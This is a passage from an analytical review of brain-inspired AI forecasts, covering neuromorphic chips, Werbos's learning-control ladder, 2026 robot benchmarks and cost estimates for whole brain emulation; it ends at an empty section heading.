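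By 2017 much of the field had accepted LeCun's standard. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* reported from a workshop at IBM's Almaden laboratory that many researchers now defined success as running deep networks on very little power. Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project at Manchester, said there that nobody had shown a high-volume application in which neuromorphic hardware beat the alternatives. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, argued that the TrueNorth demonstrations used an early, less accurate form of deep learning, and that the chip had no energy advantage once accuracy was taken into account. Dally had a commercial interest in this argument, but the CIFAR-10 results support at least his point about accuracy.

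In a paper for a chip designers' conference in February 2019, LeCun wrote that no learning algorithm for spiking neurons had come close to the accuracy of backpropagation with graded values, and that spiking circuits also seemed to perform worse than ordinary digital ones on realistic networks. In the early 1990s, his group at Bell Labs had built a specialised chip, ANNA, that ran a network for reading handwritten digits about 500 times faster than the best workstations. Within two years, off-the-shelf programmable chips had caught up, and the company replaced ANNA with software. LeCun concluded that biological inspiration "is fruitful but can be a trap". He added that hardware that works only when a signal arrives might be useful if networks became sparse, with most units silent most of the time.

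Mike Davies, who led Intel's work on the Loihi neuromorphic chips, replied at the same conference that backpropagation optimises a network but is not really learning, since it does not resemble what brains do. LeCun answered on Facebook that, as far as he knew, nobody had clearly shown a spiking network learning a complex task, according to ZDNet's *Neuromorphic computing finds new life in machine learning*.

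LeCun and Davies were partly talking about different things. LeCun meant accuracy on a fixed test, and he was right about that. Even the TrueNorth results supported him, because backpropagation had produced them. Davies cared about systems that keep adapting while they work, which those tests don't measure. *Scaling up neuromorphic computing* (Davies, 2019) described a spiking controller on Loihi that let a robot arm adjust in real time to unpredictable changes in its own mechanics. It did better than standard controllers, but those were simple textbook designs, so the result is interesting but not strong. Davies also conceded that year that the field "needs to focus more on principles and rigor", and called for agreed benchmarks, as Fierce Sensors' *Better AI research depends on benchmarks, Intel guru says* reported.

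### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Six years later, Kudithipudi and colleagues were still waiting for neuromorphic computing's "AlexNet moment", a reference to the ImageNet winner of 2012, and thought it too might come from a small machine. Most of the obstacles they described are in software. Programmers often have to work close to the level of the circuits, and a model written for one chip may not run on another. Standard AI tools, such as those that optimise a trained network for use or spread it across a data centre, have no neuromorphic equivalent. Kudithipudi and colleagues even questioned whether neurons and synapses are the right building blocks for programmers to use.

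They also said that neuromorphic computing had difficulty attracting funding. Quantum computing has attracted billions of dollars partly because of a mathematical argument that it can factor large numbers far faster than known conventional methods. Neuromorphic computing has no comparable result and can only point to the brain as an example. They quoted a forecast that the market for neuromorphic chips would reach $557 million by 2026, which is less than a thousandth of what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year.

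SpikeGPT, a spiking language model from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2023, had up to 216 million parameters. Its developers estimated that it would need about a twentieth of the operations of an ordinary model on hardware that skips silent neurons. SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2025, had up to 76 billion parameters, and its developers considered its scores comparable to those of conventional open models. Both teams trained on graphics chips and mostly estimated their savings by counting operations. A more direct test came in 2025, when researchers adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Intel's Loihi 2. It ran up to three times as fast as a small conventional model on a low-power graphics chip and used about half the energy. That is a real advantage, but at a small scale, since GPT-3 already had nearly 500 times as many parameters in 2020.

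The better prospects are small devices that watch or listen all the time. Kudithipudi and colleagues listed as promising very low-power processing of live sensor data, continual learning, learning from sparse data and coping with noise. In Davies's 2019 figures for gesture recognition, a camera that reports only the pixels that change used 10 milliwatts, and Loihi used 43 milliwatts to interpret its output, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. Static power, which the chip draws whether or not anything is moving, made up 36 of those 43 milliwatts. A chip like this therefore saves the most when its designers can cut static power too.

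### Was the missing algorithm a bottleneck?

A lack of learning algorithms was probably the main constraint on neuromorphic engineers once the TrueNorth chip worked. The largest machines now have over a thousand times as many neurons as TrueNorth, but they have few uses outside research. If hardware had been the main limit, that much growth should have led to more uses. Hasler and Marr deserve credit for calling the lack of algorithms the largest hurdle, but a reader planning a research programme from their roadmap would have spent nearly everything on circuits.

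AI as a whole did not have to wait for learning algorithms for brain-like chips, because it already had backpropagation, and ordinary neural networks have usable gradients. This counts against Versace and Chandler's case for brain-like hardware. Even their water-maze test depended on a learning method at least as much as on a chip.

No roadmap gave a date for the algorithms, so it is hard to say whether they are early or late, but some individuals made forecasts. In 2017 Furber predicted, with 80% confidence, that neuromorphic parts for mobile phones would arrive within five years. Phones still run their neural networks on conventional digital circuits. In April 2019 Sejnowski predicted that spiking neurons would bring a big shift within five to ten years and cut power use a thousandfold or more. That period ends in 2029.

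## Learning to control nonlinear systems

Unlike the designers of brain-like chips, Werbos put learning ahead of hardware and gave dates for it. He called his target Mouse Level Computational Intelligence, choosing the mouse partly because its brain has nearly all the kinds of structure found in the higher parts of a human brain. He thought human intelligence needed something more but expected a theory of the mouse to come first.

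### The control problem

Werbos described the learner's environment with two equations:

Y(t) = h(X(t), E₁(t))

X(t) = f(X(t−1), u(t−1), E₂(t))

X is the true state of the world, Y is what the learner observes, u is the learner's action, and E₁ and E₂ are random disturbances. The state depends on the previous state, the last action and chance, and the learner has only a partial, noisy view of it. When a hawk flies behind a tree, a mouse sees the same thing (Y) as on a safe day, even though its situation (X) is different. The learner does not know f or h, and it must find the actions that earn the highest average total score under a utility function U, which scores outcomes.

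The usual starting point is an equation that Richard Bellman developed in 1953. Werbos, in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, gave it in this form in 2006:

J(x(t)) = max over u(t) of ⟨U(x(t), u(t)) + J(x(t+1))⟩ / (1 + r)

J is the value function, the total score a learner can expect from state x if it acts as well as possible from then on. The angle brackets mean an average over chance, and r is a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. A learner that knows J can act well by looking one step ahead, because J accounts for everything after that, but finding J is hard.

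Approximate dynamic programming (ADP) trains a neural network to estimate J, the expected total of future scores. Werbos's design, first proposed in the early 1970s, has three networks. The Action network chooses what to do, the Model network predicts the environment and estimates its hidden state, and the Critic network estimates J. In the simplest version, the software compares the Critic's estimate before a step with the score for that step plus the estimate after it, and adjusts the Critic to shrink the difference. Reinforcement learning researchers later called essentially the same method temporal-difference learning. Werbos found that this version learned too slowly on systems of even moderate complexity.

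### A small example

Suppose a robot hops along a line and should end up at position 0. At each step it receives a penalty of x² for being at position x, plus u² for a hop of length u. Nothing is random, future penalties are not discounted, and the utility is minus the penalty. The Bellman equation can be solved exactly, and the greatest total utility from position x is J(x) ≈ −1.618x². The best hop always covers about 61.8% of the remaining distance. A robot that considered only the current step's penalty would never move, because hopping increases that penalty.

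Now there is a hole between 0.5 and 1. The robot can hop over it but must not land in it. The table shows the robot's choices from position 2.

| Landing point | Cost of this step | Cost of all later steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.40 | 6.65 |
| 0.76 (in the hole) | 5.53 | 0.94 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.62 | 6.62 |

Without the hole, a robot starting at 2 would land at 0.76. With the hole, it should stop at 1. If it starts at 1.95, it should clear the hole and land at 0.5. Moving the start by 0.05 changes the best hop from 1 to 1.45, so J now has a kink that no single smooth formula describes.

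The difference grows quickly with more variables. When a system is linear and its costs are quadratic, as in the first version of the problem, the value function for 30 variables has 465 coefficients, and engineers can compute them exactly. A nonlinear system may have kinks anywhere, and a table of J with ten levels for each of 30 variables would have 10³⁰ entries. A neural network avoids the table by learning a general shape from examples, but it learns partly from its own estimates, so its errors can compound. In 2006 Werbos thought a conventional network could manage perhaps a few dozen variables in a highly nonlinear system. He thought a mouse's brain had overcome this obstacle but engineers had not.

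### Four rungs

Werbos compared his four stages to a ladder. In 2014 he estimated that the first would take 20 to 25 years or more, and he thought people would be lucky to build full, optimal fourth-stage machines within a century. He had been more hopeful in 1992, when he believed that refining his existing designs would probably be enough to match a basic mammal brain. He added the three higher abilities later.

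At the level of **vector intelligence**, the learner assumes no special relation between its inputs. Werbos wanted this learner to be universal. He suggested defining that as doing as well as possible across environments whose rules are drawn at random from a very broad range, with simple rules more likely than complicated ones. Mathematicians had proved theorems of this kind for simple digital machines. Werbos wrote that nobody had proved one for continuous quantities, even for the easy case of learning a fixed smooth function from examples.

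Researchers built working systems much sooner than they proved theorems about them. Months before Werbos's paper appeared, DeepMind reported a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. It estimated the long-run value of each joystick move from the 28,224 pixels of four small frames. By 2015 the same design had learned 49 games, each from about 38 days of play, and had reached more than three-quarters of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. By 2018 standard algorithms could teach a simulated humanoid to run using 376 measurements of its body. These methods came with no guarantee of near-optimal behaviour, and some training runs failed.

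**Spatial intelligence.** The Atari network could handle so many inputs because pixels, unlike an arbitrary list, have a structure that a learner can exploit. A shape means much the same wherever it appears on the screen, so the network can use the same weights at every position. Werbos had explained this advantage in 2006, using the example of a handwritten ZIP code reader that Isabelle Guyon, Yann LeCun and others built at AT&T. Reusing one unit across the whole image cut the number of weights and made a large input learnable. Researchers therefore overcame the obstacle of many inputs on the second rung while the first was still unfinished.

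**Temporal intelligence.** Werbos wanted the learner to plan over several spans of time, using modified Bellman equations that handle long intervals directly. He had hoped to fund more work on these equations, but found that many practical applications needed the first two rungs first. One part of his design, the Model network, has since worked well. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to predict how a game would unfold and planned with those predictions. It matched DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without having the rules programmed into its planning.

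Language models made it possible to plan over hours. They write their plans in words and mostly don't use a value function while working. AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They depend on a record of what they have done, as a test on the robot simulator RoboColiseum showed. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had its history, but in only two when it did not. In the failed runs, it picked up the block, then kept trying the same placement.

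**Creative intelligence.** Werbos's fourth and last rung is a search among possible decisions that is good enough to move a learner off a strategy it is stuck on. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, fits part of this description because it combined a learned value function with a search through possible moves. AlphaGo came years before agents could plan long tasks, so AI reached part of the fourth rung before much of the third.

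Robots have also begun to improvise. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes a robot running Generalist's GEN-1.5 model that learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot turned the banana sideways and swept with it. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Generalist chose which demonstrations to show, so we can't tell from them how often such improvisation works.

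### Robots in 2026

Robots are a closer test of Werbos's goal than games, because nobody has written down the rules of the world they act in. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the current approach to Google's RT-2. In 2023 Google took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it answered an instruction with the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Such models are called robot foundation models when developers train them broadly and then adapt them to particular jobs.

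General models have now caught up with them on many tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems across robot-control benchmarks, and in November 2026 language models held the top two places. Playground has tracked five of these benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2026, the best system could complete a quarter of their tasks in at least four out of five attempts, up only eight percentage points from a year earlier. By November, it could complete 43%. The language models control robots by writing code, and among 21 of them, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81).

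Tests on physical robots show the same fast improvement. When the robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, making 30 attempts at each, it succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier (量子位, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found in *Project Fetch* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, finished robot-dog tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest team of employees had in August 2025. The employees were not robotics experts, and an earlier Claude had been unable to connect to the robot.

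Fine physical work is still hard for all of these systems. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and light industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Every model tested could walk the robot to its goal, and most could play a tune on a toy piano. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, Playground found that the best language model fully finished one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. Playground calculates that within a year this share would rise to about nine in ten at the pace since September, but only to about a quarter at the pace of the past two years.

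Much of the difficulty comes from contact. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, told Fortune (2025) that a robot skipping down a pavement touches only the ground, whereas picking up a bottle takes constant visual correction. GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, as 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reported. The model is also slow, and when it tried to control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, the robot lasted five seconds.

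Computing power is probably not the main limit on robots. Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects typically train with about 1% of the computation used by leading models in other fields. Data from physical work seems scarcer. Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of it, and average success on several simple tasks rose to 99%, from 64% for the previous model. Companies can already rely on robots where they control the surroundings. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey of robots, roboticists put the reliability of some warehouse systems above 99%. The survey found that robots elsewhere were typically three to ten times slower than people, and that the main bottleneck was adapting to new objects and places.

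### A fast controller under a slow planner

Werbos expected the speed problem. A learner with real foresight needs large networks that take time to settle, but smooth movement needs rapid control. He estimated that the mammal cortex runs at four to eight frames a second, and in 1987 he proposed that the brain handles the conflict with a slow planner that sets the aims and a fast controller, located in the cerebellum, that carries them out. He compared the planner to a football coach and the controller to a player.

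Some robot designers now build machines this way. *A Brain-inspired Embodied Intelligence for Fluid and Fast Reflexive Robotics Control* (January 2026) describes a system in which a graphics chip handles vision, language and planning while a neuromorphic chip handles reflexes. This makes the local control loop about ten times faster. Reflexes must be quick and use little power, so neuromorphic chips may be better suited to them than to running large models.

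Another chip in the news in 2026, from Northwestern University, imitates part of the cerebellum. Despite the title of Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*, the device looks for irregular heartbeats in electrocardiogram recordings and does not control movement. The researchers measured how individual devices responded to electrical pulses and used the results to simulate a network of them. The simulated network flagged irregular beats with 98% accuracy within a fifth of a heartbeat, and it needed about 10,000 times fewer operations than a standard transformer.

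That is a promising result for wearable monitors, but it comes from counting operations in a simulation, not from measuring energy on a finished chip. Mark Hersam, who co-led the work, told Live Science that the team had not scaled the devices to the level of commercial silicon. In Northwestern Engineering's *AI Gets a Cerebellum* (2026), he also said that the device reproduces one part of the cerebellar circuit and does not yet learn to ignore repeated events. Werbos needed the cerebellum's ability to refine movements with practice, which this device lacks.

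### How strong is Werbos's case?

The best defence of Werbos is that he forecast something harder than what AI companies built. He wanted a learner that provably approaches optimal behaviour in any environment, and nobody has one. A system that works well only on familiar problems does not meet that standard. *World Dreamer v5-lite*, an October 2026 paper on a robot model that also learns to predict its surroundings, reports 80.8% success on single-step kitchen tasks of kinds the model had trained on, but 30.6% on unfamiliar tasks with several steps. A universal learner would need to recover from a change like that by practising in the new setting, as a mouse does in a new field.

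Learning on the job is improving, though. Generalist's GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. In the Artificial Analysis test, each model got five practice runs and could use the notes and code it wrote during them in the scored attempts. Neither method includes a Critic that keeps learning throughout the machine's life, which was central to Werbos's design, but both provide some of the same benefit.

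The mouse does not meet Werbos's standard either. Nobody has proved that its brain learns near-optimally, and Werbos himself wrote that a mouse has no way to guarantee its survival. Matching a mouse and building a provably optimal system are separate goals, but he gave them the same timetable. Today's systems are far ahead of a mouse on some abilities, such as planning in language, and behind on others, such as moving quickly over rough ground while watching for danger. The proofs could still take until the 2030s, though AI systems that prove theorems may speed them up.

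Estimating value functions was an obstacle for people working on ADP. Reinforcement learning researchers ran into it too, and made progress by accepting estimates that were good enough to act on. The higher rungs needed only usable estimates from the first rung, not a finished theory, so the rungs did not have to be climbed in order. Language models avoided much of the problem by learning to predict text instead of learning by trial and error. Value functions therefore did not limit AI as a whole. This counts against Werbos more than against the chip designers, because he was aiming for general learning ability.

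His dates for the first rung have not yet passed, so they cannot have failed. Experts still disagree widely about how far off physical skill is. Scientific American compared two forecasts from 2025. In March Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, called the gap between current robots and general-purpose ones a "few-years-away problem". In September the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off. The results of late 2026 fit Huang's forecast better than those of a year earlier did, but the empty washing machines are a reason not to dismiss Brooks's.

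## Emulating a brain: computing, scanning and neuroscience

Brain emulation offered a way around the problem that occupied Werbos, because a team could copy a mouse's brain without working out how it learns. The requirements for a copy depend on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knew in 2008 or knows now. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore estimated the computing needed for each of their levels of detail.

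### What each level would take

At level 5, which tracks the electrical state of each small compartment of each neuron, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, which gives a total of 10²² operations per second. They then extrapolated from two trends in which ordinary computers had become ten times cheaper for the same speed every 6.4 years, and the world's fastest supercomputers had become ten times faster every 3.7 years.

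| Level of detail | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Ordinary computers, $1 million | Ordinary computers, $1 billion | Supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2023 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 4: spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2042 | 2023 | 2019 |
| 5: electrical state within cells | 10²² | 10,000 | 2068 | 2049 | 2033 |
| 6: adds the chemistry of each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2087 | 2068 | 2044 |
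| 9: adds the location of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1 billion | 2119 | 2100 | 2063 |
| 10: individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2201 | 2182 | 2111 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concludes that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. That date assumes either a billion-dollar budget or the supercomputer trend. With $1 million and ordinary computers, the date is 2068.

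The inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸, and the level 5 figure is ten times too high because it treats the computation needed per millisecond as the computation needed per update. Neither error matters much, because a tenfold error moves a date by only about five years, as Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out. A larger problem is that the supercomputer column's heading gives a budget of $1 million, but the column starts from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which they price at about $100 million in an appendix. The column is better read as the date when the world's largest computer reaches each speed.

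Read that way, the trend was a good forecast. A supercomputer first passed 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test in 2022, three years late. AI clusters then overtook the trend, at least in the 16-bit arithmetic they use. Colossus, with 100,000 H100 chips, reached about 10²⁰ in 2024, two years early. If the record for the largest AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, one site would reach the level 5 figure in about 2028, five years early, though it would cost tens of billions of dollars.

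Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing to be a harder requirement to meet than memory, but memory has proved harder. A thousand H100 GPUs can do the processing they estimated for level 4, while holding its 8,000 terabytes in memory takes 100,000 of them.

### Sandberg's three dates

To the date for hardware, Sandberg's 2014 model adds one for scanning and one for neuroscience, and emulation arrives at the latest of the three. Each of the 100,000 runs went through the same steps:

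1. Draw a level of detail, centred on the electrical models around level 5, and look up the computing it needs.
2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a future for the price of computing, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical prices. The curve flattens eventually because physics limits computers.
4. Find the year, if there is one, when the budget buys enough computing. This is the hardware date.
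5. Draw a year within the next 30 when large-scale scanning research begins. Add about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10, for the scanning date.
6. From the same starting year, draw the neuroscience date with a standard deviation of 30 years.

In half of the successful runs, emulation arrived before 2064. Surveys have sometimes attributed that date to the 2008 roadmap, which does not include it. Sandberg also ran the model on an older set of computer prices compiled by the economist William Nordhaus. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published shares.

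| | Main price data | Nordhaus price data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Runs in which computing never becomes sufficient | 20% | 51% |
| Hardware last, among successful runs | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience last, among successful runs | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning last, among successful runs | 8% | 17% |
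| Stopped or delayed longest by hardware, all runs | 65% | 67% |
| Delayed longest by neuroscience, all runs | 28% | 25% |
| Delayed longest by scanning, all runs | 6% | 8% |

With the Nordhaus data, neuroscience seems to be the main obstacle, but only because so many runs in which hardware failed altogether are left out. The 32% figure for hardware must refer to successful runs, since hardware stopped 51% of all runs for good. If the figure for the main data also covers only successful runs, hardware was the obstacle in about two-thirds of all runs with either set of prices. The 2064 median also leaves out the 20% of runs that never succeed, so the chance of emulation by then was about 40%, not 50%.

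The model is biased towards hardware as the obstacle. Computing can level off before it is sufficient, but neuroscience always succeeds in the end because Sandberg assumed that researchers can work out how to turn a scan into a working brain model. He called this assumption optimistic and said neuroscience was the hardest part to estimate. If he had allowed neuroscience to fail in some runs, it would have been the obstacle in a larger share of runs.

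He also described what outsiders would see in each case. If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers emulate small animals first and then wait for computers powerful enough for bigger brains. If neuroscience is last, the field may seem to make no progress for a long time and then succeed suddenly, with enough spare computing power to run many copies at once. This allows an early check of the forecast, because computers have long been powerful enough to emulate a worm or a fly.

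### Short of data

Seventeen years after the roadmap, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the whole field and concluded that models are "severely data-constrained" and that raw processing power is no longer the main hardware problem.

Simulating a mouse neuron takes an estimated 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A mouse brain's 70 million neurons would therefore need about 0.1 petaflops (10¹⁴ operations per second) and 1 to 2 terabytes. One recent AI processor can do that arithmetic, but holding the data takes four to seven of them, at 288 gigabytes each. If a human neuron needs the same, 86 billion of them would need at most 0.34 exaflops, or about 340 H100s, and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of 16,000 to 32,000 H100s. These estimates are consistent with the rough count in Schons's *Building Brains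 on a Computer* of 20 graphics processors for a mouse and 20,000 for a human.

Even a cluster with enough memory may run slowly because its processors are waiting for data. Over the past two decades, peak processing speed has grown threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over 16 years, those rates compound to about 6,600-fold, 43-fold and 15-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues thought a more detailed model of a human brain, with five compartments per neuron, would need a cluster close to the size of Colossus. All these estimates leave out long-term changes in synapses, hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

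In the largest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation has as many neurons as a human brain, but without more detailed data it is not a copy of any particular person's brain.

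A better model needs measurements of what neurons do, which are scarce. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons, about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, and roughly a million neurons in a mouse, just over 1%. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second. Sampling a million cells 20 times a second gives 20 million, about 1/700 of that. Recording more neurons in living mammals is difficult because tissue scatters light and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

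More recording would not always show which neurons drive which. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and neuron C fires soon after. C may be driven equally by both, or almost entirely by A, and the recordings would look the same. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to silence A and see whether C still fires. A brain model has thousands to trillions of such ambiguities, so Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to stimulate or silence neurons systematically in small animals, then use the results to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour.

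### Worms and flies

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could start trying to emulate an invertebrate brain immediately. The worm *C. elegans* was the obvious choice, with about 300 neurons and a connectome that biologists had published in 1986. Schons notes that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so computing was no obstacle.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, built a detailed simulated body and nervous system that can crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back. In BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, signals pass both ways. Its simulated worm senses a chemical trail and moves towards the source in a realistic zigzag. The team modelled 136 of the neurons and checked five of them against electrical recordings. They used an optimiser to find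 synapse strengths that reproduced recorded brain activity, rather than measuring the strengths directly. Other strengths might have reproduced the activity equally well.

The worm's wiring diagram also leaves out part of the signalling between its neurons. In 2023 researchers switched on individual neurons with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from the connectome's predictions, because neurons also release molecules that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one kind of these molecules, and the models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed leave them out.

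Another group ignored the wiring and trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. The researchers' scaling estimate implied that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

Some of this difficulty is specific to the worm. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, which makes neurons hard to follow under a microscope, and many of its neurons do not fire spikes. Schons therefore argues that the lack of a worm emulation is weaker evidence about larger animals than critics assume. That is a fair defence of the field's prospects, but it doesn't support the 2008 view that nothing stood in the way.

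The fruit fly has produced the more impressive result. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model that links over 127,000 neurons through the 50 million synapses of a fly's connectome. Every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs, leaking charge and firing at a threshold. The team used each neuron's predicted chemical messenger to infer whether it excites or inhibits others, and tuned only one number for the whole brain, the strength of a synapse. They set it so that strongly stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding muscle's neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. Without further fitting, 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments on flies.

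This is good evidence that wiring carries much of the information about simple reflexes. But the 91% covers two well-studied circuits and does not measure how much of a fly the model reproduces. The model has no electrical junctions, memory or body, and its neurons are silent until an experimenter stimulates them. The team also treated dopamine and similar messengers as plain excitation. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word emulation for a model that also has accurate compartments within neurons, several interacting chemical signalling systems, synapses that grow and disappear, and nearly a whole body. The fly model meets few of these conditions.

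A video of a walking virtual fly can easily make a brain emulation look more complete than it is. Two teams have built realistic simulated fly bodies, but conventional controllers, in one case a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, produce the walking and flying. Someone could connect Shiu's model to such a body and use it to determine when the fly walks or grooms, while the controller moved the legs. A company that says it has uploaded a fly should therefore show which movements the connectome produces, what happens when the wiring is shuffled, and whether the virtual fly can learn. Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, also has a commercial interest in the field through equity in Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, as the report discloses.

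### The rules of synaptic change

Learning may be the hardest part of a brain to copy. A connectome records synapses at one moment, but synapses change with experience. An emulation needs the rules for those changes to behave like the original brain for more than a few minutes. Without them, it could at best recall old memories, but not form new ones. Sandberg and Bostrom listed learning among the things a full emulation must reproduce, but the usual estimates of computing requirements leave it out.

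Spike-timing-dependent plasticity partly describes how synapses change, but its simple form fails to predict what happens when neurons fire quickly or in bursts. More elaborate rules include the effects of several spikes at once or of calcium entering the cell. Even these cover only the early part of a process that continues for hours or days through chains of chemical reactions, which researchers can hardly observe in living tissue.

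Mapping a brain at the resolution of synapses destroys it, so nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns something. Researchers can compare trained and untrained animals instead, but individuals differ even without training. In worms of the same age and sex, up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between animals.

Small errors in a learning rule also accumulate. If a rule strengthened a synapse by 0.1% an hour too much, after a month the synapse would be twice as strong as it should be. A real brain has ways of correcting such drift, and an emulation would need them too. Current tests last only seconds or minutes, so they would not reveal an error that small. In the leading benchmark for larval zebrafish, for instance, a model has to predict 30 seconds of activity.

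A fairly crude learning rule might be enough, since brains work despite noise and damage, and artificial networks learn well with rules that no brain uses. But an emulation with a substitute rule would gradually become a different mind from the one its builders scanned, so it would not serve anyone who wants to copy a particular person. Sandberg's model included all of this in its estimate of the neuroscience date, and the 30-year standard deviation it used for that date seems sensible.

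### The price of a wiring diagram

Scanning has advanced faster than the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent larval zebrafish projects about $100. Most of the saving came from faster electron microscopes and from AI that traces neurons through the images.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a mouse connectome. According to Schons, the estimate was $200 to $300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and $7 to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing errors. The whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough. The table applies each cost per neuron to whole brains.

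| Basis | Cost per neuron | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm connectome | $16,500 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| Recent zebrafish projects | $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Schons's estimate for a mouse | $1.40 | $100 million | $120 billion |

The human figures are probably too low, since a human brain has about twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain. The lowest figure is only a fraction of what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year.

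Whether costs can fall that far depends mainly on the cost of correcting errors. The local branches of one difficult mouse neuron can take 40 hours to check. At that rate a whole brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or $28 billion at $10 an hour. In 2025 Google researchers reported that PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes and judges ways of joining neuron fragments, let people correct 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If this held across a mouse brain, the cost would drop to about $330 million. Swelling the tissue with a gel could also help, because cheaper light microscopes could then image it. So could giving each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can match up broken pieces. Researchers have imaged whole mouse brains swollen this way, but too coarsely to trace every connection. Nobody has yet used either method to map a whole mammalian brain down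 to its synapses.

The largest samples finished so far are tiny. A map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2% of the animal's brain, contains some 120,000 neurons, and people had checked fewer than 2,000 of their axons by January 2025. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health committed $150 million over five years to 11 projects, some of which aim for samples ten times larger. A change in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seems to have hurt one of the largest projects, a $33 million effort led by Harvard, though the work has continued.

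A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Imaging a mouse brain would take 20 of the fastest electron microscopes four years, so imaging a human brain in the same time would need 48,000. The uncompressed images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025, although compression could shrink that a hundredfold.

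### The Human Brain Project

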